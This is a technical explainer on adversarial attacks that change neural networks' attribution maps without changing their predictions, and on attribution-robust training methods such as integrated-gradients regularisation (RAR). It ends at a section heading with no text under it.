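# Training neural networks to give stable attribution maps

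## How can an explanation change when the prediction does not?

An attribution map scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heat map over the image. People use these maps to check what a network relies on. If a classifier labels a tissue slide malignant, a pathologist may want to know which patch led to that label before deciding where to take a biopsy.

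An attribution attack alters an image too slightly for a viewer to notice and leaves the predicted class unchanged, but makes the attribution map highlight a different part of the image. Attribution-robust training tries to prevent such attacks by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the trained network's maps change little when the image changes slightly.

### What the maps measure

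The simplest attribution map comes from the input gradient. Let $f(x)$ be the score that a network assigns to its predicted class on input $x$. The input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists the derivative of that score with respect to each feature. For an image, each derivative measures how fast the score changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter. The absolute values of these derivatives form a saliency map.

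A gradient describes the score only in the immediate surroundings of $x$, so it can miss a feature's effect where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the single-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0,z)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map assigns no importance to the only feature.

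Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline is an input that represents the absence of anything to classify, often a black image. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output between baseline and input. The two are equal because IG always satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral, and each point requires one gradient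 computation.

Changing the baseline can change an attribution even when the model, the input and the prediction stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, each feature gets half the credit, while with a baseline of $(1,0)$, $x_2$ gets all of it. Because this change requires no attack, a fair test of stability has to hold the baseline fixed.

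In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) describe a coarser map, computed at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. They weight each of that layer's feature maps by the gradient of the class score, averaged over that feature map. Adding up the weighted feature maps and setting negative values to zero gives a heat map of perhaps 14 × 14 cells.

### The attack, step by step

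The standard attack comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. They posed the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let $I(x)$ be the map for image $x$, rescaled so that its scores sum to one, and let $D$ measure how far apart two maps are. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

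$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

The first constraint, the perturbation budget, limits the change in each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$. The second requires the predicted class to stay the same. Because of the rescaling, the attacker gains nothing by making the whole map fainter or stronger and has to move importance from some pixels to others.

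Later papers call the search procedure the iterative feature importance attack, or IFIA. It runs as follows.

1. Compute the map of the original image and note its $k$ highest-scored pixels. Define $D$ as minus the total score that those pixels hold in the new map, so that $D$ rises as they lose importance.
2. Starting from the original image, compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel.
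3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises $D$.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 rounds with a step size of 0.5.
6. Among all the images produced along the way, discard those with a different predicted class and return the one with the largest $D$.

The class constraint takes effect only in the last step. The earlier steps don't steer the search towards images that keep their label, so the attack depends on such images being plentiful, which they are. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant that checks the label in every round and stops as soon as it changes.

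Other choices of $D$ give other attacks. One moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. Another concentrates importance in a region the attacker picks. On a photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image correctly.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested the top-$k$ and centre-of-mass attacks on 512 ImageNet photographs that a SqueezeNet classifier had labelled correctly. The attacks targeted saliency maps, integrated gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the layers. Both attacks changed the attribution maps far more than random noise of the same size did, while the network's confidence in its prediction did not change significantly. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack,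 but the attacks still worked on it.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can go beyond spoiling a map and choose what replaces it. Their procedure minimises

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ is any target map the attacker likes, and $g$ is the network's full vector of outputs. This is a stricter condition than keeping the label, since the second term holds the score of every class in place. On a VGG-16 network they gave images of one thing the maps of another, a dog with the map of a cat for instance, for six attribution methods and 100 images per method. No classification changed, and the median shift in the output vector was around 0.001. In one demonstration the new map was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

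Those networks are old, but newer architectures are also vulnerable. The attack in *eXIAA* (2025) altered saliency maps and integrated gradients on ImageNet for both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. Prediction confidence changed by less than 5% on average, except at the highest attack strengths.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the explanation changes because of the network, not the attribution method. A saliency map correctly shows the network's local sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the two maps differ because that sensitivity differs. This argument is the best reason to look for a remedy in training. Evidence in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also suggests that the network is partly responsible. On a well-trained CIFAR-10 model, IG ranked last among the attribution methods tested on a common stability measure, but on a badly trained model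 it ranked fourth.

### Flat outputs, turning gradients

How can the sensitivity change so much while the output barely moves? A made-up function shows that the two have little to do with each other. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_2)$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1,1)$, so a saliency map rates the two features as equally important. Increasing $x_2$ by about 0.016 raises the output by only 0.01 but changes the gradient to $(1,0)$, so the map now gives the second feature no importance. The sine term's amplitude is too small to matter for the prediction, but its maximum slope is as large as any other in the function.

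The general statement uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the features. For a small perturbation,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

A saliency map is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, so how fast it changes depends on the second derivatives (the Hessian $H$) rather than the first derivatives, which determine how fast the prediction changes. A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient is the same everywhere and no change to the input can alter its saliency map.

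Ghorbani and colleagues analysed the simplest model with any curvature, a single unit $f(x) = g(w\cdot x)$ with a smooth nonlinearity $g$. If the attacker moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, each gradient entry changes by the fraction

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

The important term is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have a fixed overall length and roughly equal sizes, this sum grows with the square root of the number of features, from about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image to about 388 for a 224 × 224 one. Many tiny changes add up, as they do in ordinary adversarial attacks on predictions. The small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet photographs in the experiments, which is consistent with this.

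The single unit explains the size of the effect but not the reshuffling. The fraction above is the same for every feature, so the whole gradient grows or shrinks together and the rescaled map does not change at all. Reshuffling needs at least two hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer the gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j\cdot x)\, w_j$$

Each hidden unit $j$ contributes a fixed pattern $w_j$ over the pixels to the attribution map, weighted by the slope $g'$. A perturbation that raises some slopes and lowers others changes the map. With thousands of units, a perturbation can weaken the patterns on a dog and strengthen those on the grass behind it, while the effects on the class score roughly cancel.

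Ghorbani and colleagues proved, for a simple two-layer case, that the attribution map and the score generally change fastest in different input directions. They also measured the angle between these directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the map's fragility can be orthogonal to the prediction's.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same idea geometrically. All the inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. To keep the output constant, an attacker moves the input along this surface, and the gradient changes direction as the surface bends. The normalised gradient therefore changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between the two images because the surface may wind.

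Curvature is still the working explanation for why an attribution map can change when the prediction does not. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) base their analysis of gradient-based maps on the input Hessian, for both convolutional networks and transformers. They find that maps made from a transformer's attention weights follow a different rule.

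### ReLU and softplus

Many image classifiers use the ReLU nonlinearity, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink at $z=0$, where it does not exist. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Within one piece, every unit is either on or off, the class score is a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient is constant. So $H$ is zero almost everywhere, and the argument above seems to imply that the map should be perfectly stable, which contradicts the instability this section sets out to explain.

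The gradient is stable only until the input crosses a crease, the boundary between two linear pieces of the network's function. At a crease, a unit switches on or off, its pattern enters or leaves the sum that forms the gradient, and the gradient jumps. The score does not jump, because the pieces meet at the crease. As Sarpong and Commey put it, the prediction is piecewise linear and the attribution piecewise constant. All of the function's curvature is at the creases, and a large network has enough of them that a small step can cross many.

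This matters for anyone who needs to differentiate a gradient. Step 2 of the attack asks how the map would change if a pixel changed. For a saliency map on a ReLU network, automatic differentiation returns zero, and the search has no direction to follow. The usual way out is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

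The second derivative of softplus is a bump centred on $z=0$ with height $\beta/4$. A larger $\beta$ gives a closer fit to ReLU and a taller, narrower bump. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both computed their perturbations on a softplus copy of the network, and the attacks still worked when tested on the original ReLU network. For IG, this substitution also has theoretical support, because *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the attributions of ReLU networks coincide with those of their softplus approximations.

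The swap can also help the defender. For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the curvature is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights, so a smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound on how much an attacker can change the map. They proposed computing maps on a softplus copy with $\beta$ around 1 and keeping the original network for predictions. This requires no retraining, but the smoothed map describes the copy, not the original network.

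The value of $\beta$ is easy to overlook in a results table, but Ivankay and colleagues found that it significantly affects how robust a network appears. A poor approximation misdirects the attacker's search, so the maps look more stable than they are. Vision transformers mostly avoid this issue because their default nonlinearity, GELU, is already smooth.

### Scoring the damage

Researchers mostly report two numbers for how much of a map survives an attack. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that remain in the top $k$ after the attack. Kendall's tau compares the whole ranking. It is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones.

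Suppose five features have scores (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) and an attack changes them to (4, 5, 3, 2, 1). Of the ten pairs of features, nine keep their order and one reverses, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The top-2 intersection is 100% because the same two features still have the highest scores, but the top-1 intersection is 0% because the highest-scoring feature has changed. The same small swap can therefore look like perfect stability, mild damage or total failure depending on the measure, and top-$k$ results with different values of $k$ are not comparable.

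Definitions of tau vary as well. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the share of pairs that keep their order. On that scale the example scores 0.9, and two unrelated maps would score about 0.5.

Tau became common after Chen, Wu and colleagues chose it for *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) over Spearman's rank correlation, which Ghorbani and colleagues had used. On two of their datasets, traffic signs and flowers, Spearman's correlation often stayed high when the maps had visibly changed. Tau can also understate a change. In one of their examples, a photograph of a windflower, an attack on an ordinarily trained network left only 0.1% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000, but tau was still 0.26.

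Top-$k$ intersection and rank correlation both ignore where the pixels are. If importance moves from a top-$k$ pixel to its neighbour, top-$k$ intersection falls as much as if it had moved across the image, although a viewer would see the same heat map. In experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, randomly raising or lowering every pixel's value with $\varepsilon = 8$ left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 on average, but the overall shape of the maps changed little. They found that the displacement of the map's centre of mass tracked what people perceive better than either measure did. A low top-$k$ intersection alone is therefore weak evidence that an attack would mislead a human reader.

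### Putting the attack inside training

The idea of training against an attacker is older than attribution attacks. It comes from work on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network predict the wrong class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence, adversarial training, as one problem nested inside another:

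$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the classification loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the perturbation within the budget that gives the largest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. In practice, each training step runs the attack on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data.

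The usual attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each round moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then keeps the result within the perturbation budget. IFIA uses nearly the same loop but increases the map change $D$ instead of the loss. This takes more computation because $D$ already contains a gradient, which each round must differentiate again.

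No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so it matters how close PGD gets. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this to suggest that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. But their evidence is about the classification loss, and a search for changes in the attribution map may not behave as well.

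Attribution-robust training keeps the nested structure and changes what the attacker is after. Ivankay and colleagues give the general form:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{(x,y)} \Big\{\, \ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon} d\big[S(\tilde{x}),\, S(x)\big] \Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss $\ell$ on the unaltered input. The second term measures the largest change in the attribution map $S$ that an attacker can cause within the budget, where $d$ measures how much two maps differ. The weight of the second term relative to the first is $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. At a very large $\lambda$, the easiest way to lower the total is to make the network close to linear, which would keep a saliency map from changing but make the classifier inaccurate.

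Ivankay and colleagues give a second version, in which the attacker tries to increase both the classification loss and the change in the map, so that training protects predictions as well as maps. When $\lambda = 0$, this version reduces to adversarial training.

Training computes the maximum in the formula with an attack such as IFIA, which finds a large change in the map but not necessarily the largest. A small penalty may therefore mean that the network's maps are stable or only that the search got stuck, which happens easily with ReLU because its second derivatives are missing. Even a stable map may be wrong about what the network uses, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Methods that follow this general form differ mainly in their choice of $S$ and $d$. The first, robust attribution regularization (RAR), uses integrated gradients for $S$.

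## How does a penalty on integrated gradients work?

Integrated gradients (IG) usually explain a class score by comparing an image with a baseline, such as a black image. In robust attribution regularization (RAR), Chen and colleagues instead apply IG to the classification loss, with the clean training image as the baseline, and integrate along the line from that image to a perturbed copy. This gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the change in the loss. Training penalizes the size of these numbers for the perturbed copy that makes them largest.

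### An itemised change in the loss

Let $\ell_y(x)$ be the loss on image $x$ with the correct label $y$ held fixed, and let $\tilde{x}$ be a perturbed copy of $x$. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\ell_y}(x,\tilde{x}) = (\tilde{x}_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell_y\big(x + t(\tilde{x}-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A pixel that the attacker doesn't change has an attribution of zero. By completeness, the attributions of all pixels add up to $\ell_y(\tilde{x}) - \ell_y(x)$. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, the attributions add up to 0.3, and one pixel might contribute +0.4 and another −0.1.

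The training objective adds a penalty on this vector to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x}\in N(x,\varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

Here $N(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of images within the perturbation budget. The size function $s$ turns the vector into a single number. Most of the theory in *Robust Attribution Regularization* is about the effects of different choices of $s$. Some choices reduce RAR to older training methods.

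Ivankay and colleagues recover RAR from the general form of attribution-robust training by using the clean image as the baseline for both maps. The clean image's attribution relative to itself is zero everywhere, so the distance between the two maps is the size of $\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})$.

*Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) describes the RAR penalty as the difference between two ordinary maps, one for each image. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) writes this as an equation, with a black image as the baseline of both maps. The equation is correct for the total over all pixels but generally not for individual pixels. One example is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, a clean input of $(1,0)$ and a perturbed input of $(1,1)$, ignoring the budget.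 The clean input's map is $(0,0)$ and the perturbed input's map is $(0.5, 0.5)$, a difference of $(0.5, 0.5)$. IG along the straight line from the clean input to the perturbed one gives $(0,1)$, because only $x_2$ changes. Both vectors add up to 1, but they divide it differently because a feature's share depends on the path.

RAR's penalty depends only on gradients within the budget around a training image, while a map with a black baseline depends on gradients along the whole path from black to the image. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the maps people look at will stay the same, and only experiments can show whether they do.

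### Adding up the attributions gives adversarial training

Suppose $s$ simply adds up the attributions, and $\lambda = 1$. By completeness, the sum equals the change in the loss, so the quantity inside the expectation becomes

$$\ell_y(x) + \max_{\tilde{x}}\big[\ell_y(\tilde{x}) - \ell_y(x)\big] = \max_{\tilde{x}}\,\ell_y(\tilde{x})$$

The clean loss cancels, leaving the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises. Adversarial training therefore already controls attributions to some extent, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues found that robust predictions and robust attributions tend to occur together.

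The control is weak because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If one pixel has an attribution of +0.3 and another −0.3, the sum is 0, but the 1-norm, which adds absolute values, is 0.6.

An attacker can often avoid this cancellation by changing the second pixel in the opposite direction, so that both pixels raise the loss. The sum and the 1-norm come apart when neither direction works, which requires a curved loss. A made-up example is

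$$\ell(x_1,x_2) = 1 + 30x_1^2 - 30x_2^2$$

with a clean input of $(0,0)$ and a budget of 0.1. Moving both features to 0.1 gives attributions of exactly +0.3 and −0.3 and leaves the loss at 1. Any change to $x_2$ lowers the loss, so the attacker in adversarial training changes only $x_1$ and raises the loss by 0.3. An attacker who maximises the 1-norm changes both features and gets a penalty of 0.6. Adversarial training puts no pressure on the network to reduce the effect of $x_2$, however large it is.

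The 1-norm also limits how much the loss can change, since a sum can never be larger than the sum of the absolute values:

$$|\ell_y(\tilde{x}) - \ell_y(x)| \le \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,\tilde{x})\|_1$$

A network with a small 1-norm penalty everywhere in the budget therefore has a nearly constant loss there too.

### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of RAR. IG-NORM uses the 1-norm as the size function:

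$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x}\in N(x,\varepsilon)} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,\tilde{x})\|_1\Big]$$

IG-SUM-NORM uses the sum plus $\beta$ times the 1-norm, with $\lambda = 1$. As before, the sum turns the clean loss into the perturbed loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in N(x,\varepsilon)} \big\{\ell(\tilde{x},y;\theta) + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,\tilde{x})\|_1\big\}\Big]$$

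This is adversarial training with an extra term for attributions, which disappears at $\beta = 0$. In the made-up example, an attacker who changes only $x_1$ reaches $1.3 + 0.3\beta$, while one who changes both features reaches $1 + 0.6\beta$. The attacker gains by also changing the second feature only when $\beta$ is above 1, because each unit of attribution this adds to the 1-norm also takes a unit off the loss. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ on three of their four datasets and $\beta = 1$ on the fourth, traffic signs, so this kind of cancellation could still go unpenalized.

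The theory also covers attributions to hidden units instead of pixels. As the image moves in a straight line from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, the activations of the hidden layer trace a curve, and integrating along that curve divides the change in the loss among the hidden units. In the extreme case, the loss itself is treated as the layer. It has only one entry, so the 1-norm penalty is $|\ell_y(\tilde{x}) - \ell_y(x)|$. With $\lambda = 1$, the resulting objective is never lower than that of adversarial training, because the penalty counts decreases in the loss as well as increases.

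A NeurIPS reviewer asked Chen and colleagues whether the hidden-layer option had any practical value. They pointed to the result about the loss and said they were still working on hidden layers. Both IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM use the pixels.

### One segment gives input-gradient regularisation

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equal segments of the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\ell_y}(x,\tilde{x}) \approx \frac{\tilde{x}_i - x_i}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial \ell_y\big(x+\tfrac{k}{m}(\tilde{x}-x)\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

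With $m = 1$, only the gradient at the clean image remains, and the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Each pixel contributes $|\tilde{x}_i - x_i|$ times the size of its gradient, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, in either direction. The largest possible 1-norm is then

$$\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i \left|(\tilde{x}_i - x_i)\frac{\partial \ell_y(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_y(x)\|_1$$

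This is input-gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the loss gradient. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in 1992. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the budget limits the $p$-norm of the perturbation and $1/p + 1/q = 1$, then setting $s = \|\cdot\|_1^q$ and $\lambda = \lambda'/\varepsilon^q$ gives the penalty $\lambda'\|\nabla_x \ell_y(x)\|_q^q$.

The one-segment version doesn't require a search for a perturbed image, but it doesn't account for how the gradient changes nearby. In the made-up example, the gradient at $(0,0)$ is zero, so input-gradient regularisation gives a penalty of 0. With the same loss and budget, adversarial training gives 0.3 and IG-NORM gives 0.6. A larger $m$ includes gradients from farther along the line, which reflect the curvature.

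### Why linear models need no special treatment

Cancellation disappears in a network with a single layer. Consider a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ and loss $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is differentiable, convex and never decreasing. Logistic regression is one example. Chen and colleagues prove that for $\lambda = 1$ and a limit on the change to each pixel, IG-NORM and adversarial training both reduce to

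$$\min_w\; \sum_{(x,y)} g\big(-y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

Suppose $w = (2,-1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The extra term is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$. If $x = (1, 0.5)$ and $y = +1$, the classifier's score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The worst perturbation lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, which gives $(0.9, 0.6)$ and a score of 1.2. With the logistic loss $g(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, the loss rises from 0.201 to 0.263. IG divides this rise of 0.062 in proportion to each feature's effect on the score, so $x_1$ gets 0.041 and $x_2$ gets 0.021. Both attributions are positive, so their sum equals their 1-norm.

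The attacker can always do this in a linear model, because the direction in which each feature raises the loss never changes. Because the loss is convex, no perturbation can lower it by more than the worst perturbation raises it. In the example, the opposite perturbation lowers the loss by only 0.048, to 0.153.

Adding 0.3 inside $g$ treats every example as if its score were 0.3 worse, so the classifier has to place examples well past the decision boundary. Statisticians call this a soft margin because an example may fall short of it, though this raises the loss. For logistic regression, then, adversarial training is already attribution-robust training in RAR's sense, and a special penalty can make a difference only in models with hidden layers.

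The theorem also shows that RAR penalises how strongly the loss responds to the pixels, whether or not the gradient changes direction. The penalty here is above zero even for a linear classifier, whose saliency map is the same for every image. A penalty on curvature in the class score would be zero for this model. RAR's penalty reaches zero only if the loss is constant throughout the budget.

### Perturbing the whole dataset

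Chen and colleagues give a second formulation, which limits how far the attacker moves images on average across the data distribution, instead of limiting the movement of each image. The attacker may therefore move some images a long way and leave others alone. The penalty is the largest average size of the resulting attributions. They prove that if the fixed limit is replaced by subtracting an amount proportional to the movement from the attacker's objective, the problem separates into one problem per image, almost the same as the original objective. They then use only the original. One reviewer called the section "gratuitous". In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Chen and colleagues defended it as reassurance that two schools of robust optimisation lead to nearly the same training objective.

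### The training loop

RAR uses the same loop as adversarial training but gives the attacker a different goal.

1. **Attack step.** Hold the weights fixed. Starting from a random point within the budget, use PGD to look for the perturbed image $x^\star$ with the largest value of the inner term. For IG-NORM this is $\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x^\star)\|_1$, and for IG-SUM-NORM it is $\ell(x^\star) + \beta\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x^\star)\|_1$.
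2. **Gradient step.** Hold $x^\star$ fixed. Compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the weights and update them.

The random start is important for IG-NORM because a search that began at the clean image would have no direction to follow. Every attribution is zero there, and the absolute value is not differentiable at zero.

The attack step and the gradient step each have their own segment count $m$. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used 10 segments in the attack step and 50 in the gradient step. The attack ran for 40 rounds, so it needed 400 points on the line per image, and 50 segments would have raised that to 2,000. For the attack on traffic signs and flowers, they used 5 segments and 7 rounds. The attack therefore uses a rougher estimate of the attributions than the gradient step does, and may miss perturbations that a finer estimate would reveal.

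Both steps need second derivatives. Those of a ReLU network's class score are zero almost everywhere, but those of the loss are not, because the usual cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the scores. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, use a formula for this curvature:

$$\tilde{H}_x = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

Here $W$ holds the gradients of all the class scores with respect to the input, and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. Applying IG to the loss therefore gives the search some second-order information that applying it to a class score would not. The formula leaves out the jumps in the gradient where units switch on or off, so this information is incomplete. It also shrinks as the network becomes confident, because the matrix in the middle goes to zero when one probability approaches 1.

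### Trouble with optimisation

Training did not bring the penalty down very far. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues found that when IG-NORM training stopped, the loss was typically about 1 but the 1-norm of the attributions was still 10 to 20. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty made up more than nine tenths of the training objective. Across their experiments, the penalty typically ended in the tens to hundreds.

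Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of ineffective optimisation and offered two possible reasons. Second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or the architecture may be inherently unsuited to robust attributions. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether "architecture" meant neural networks in general or the particular ones in the paper. In their reply to the reviewers, Chen and colleagues said the main problem was depth. As they added layers, gradient descent followed very unstable paths, apparently because of the second-order information. Their own networks were small. They used two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer for MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet with five residual units for the traffic signs and flowers.

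A high final penalty doesn't prove that the optimiser failed. To reach zero, a network would need a loss that stays constant within the perturbation budget around each training image, while still separating the classes, and it is unclear how close a small network could get. The instability is better evidence of a problem, and the results for different segment counts also suggest one. Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with $m$, the number of segments in the gradient step, set to each multiple of 10 from 10 to 100. A larger $m$ approximates the integral better, but it did not make the maps steadily more stable under attack. The top-100 intersection was 71% at $m=50$, 64% at 60, 71% at 90 and 60% at 100. This scatter looks more like noise in training than an effect of the approximation, and it makes their choice of 50 less meaningful than it seems.

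Training was also sensitive to the penalty weight. It did not converge if $\lambda$ or $\beta$ was too large, and the attributions gained little robustness if the weight was too small. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever gave the most robust attributions.

Other groups had similar difficulties. Wang and colleagues ran the released IG-NORM code with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They found it sensitive to the initial weights and much slower to converge than the methods they compared it with, so they reported the best of several attempts. That attempt gave the most robust attributions in their comparison, but training took much longer and accuracy was much lower. Because it was the best attempt, it is better evidence of what the objective can achieve than of what to expect from a single run. Singh and colleagues cite the instability as a limit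 on RAR's wider use in computer vision and as part of their argument for a different training method.

RAR can work on deeper networks. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, used both versions of RAR to train an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and both gave much more stable maps than ordinary training. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues list RAR among the explicit penalties that do not scale easily. They propose replacing the penalty with a larger learning rate, which under idealised assumptions leads training towards networks with less curvature in the input.

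### Is this the right thing to penalise?

The NeurIPS reviewers of Chen and colleagues' paper liked the connection between robust predictions and robust attributions but questioned the value of more stable maps. One argued that the evaluation metrics were bound to improve because the training objective penalizes changes in attributions. In their reply, Chen and colleagues agreed that the gains follow directly from the objective and that the metrics capture only one form of brittleness. They may have conceded too much, because a low penalty does not guarantee stable rankings in ordinary attribution maps, and the experiments tested whether those rankings became more stable.

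The same reviewer asked for examples of maps that are robust but completely wrong, and the area chair backed the request in the summary of the reviews. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Chen and colleagues said that such maps are easy to produce with a model that behaves the same way on every input. They argued that RAR avoids this because it also requires a small training error, which should push the network towards features that are both stable and predictive. This answers only part of the objection, because a small training error rules out a useless classifier but does not establish that IG correctly describes how a good classifier reaches its decisions. Another reviewer gave the example of a pathology model and asked whether RAR was a surface-level fix for a deeper problem with attribution. Chen and colleagues answered that stable attributions are necessary for trust but not sufficient.

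Sarkar and colleagues object to the 1-norm itself because it treats equal changes in attribution the same regardless of how important the pixel was originally, although a highly scored pixel may need more protection. They also note that RAR considers attributions only for the correct class.

Wang and Kong show that perturbed maps at the same 1-norm distance from the original can have very different rank correlations with it. Suppose three pixels have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the first score to 0.7 changes the map by 0.2 in the 1-norm and keeps the order. Swapping the other two scores also changes the map by 0.2, but it reverses their order. If the user cares about which pixels matter most, the first change is harmless and the second is harmful, yet a 1-norm penalty is the same for both.

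## Can training protect the ranking of features instead of their exact scores?

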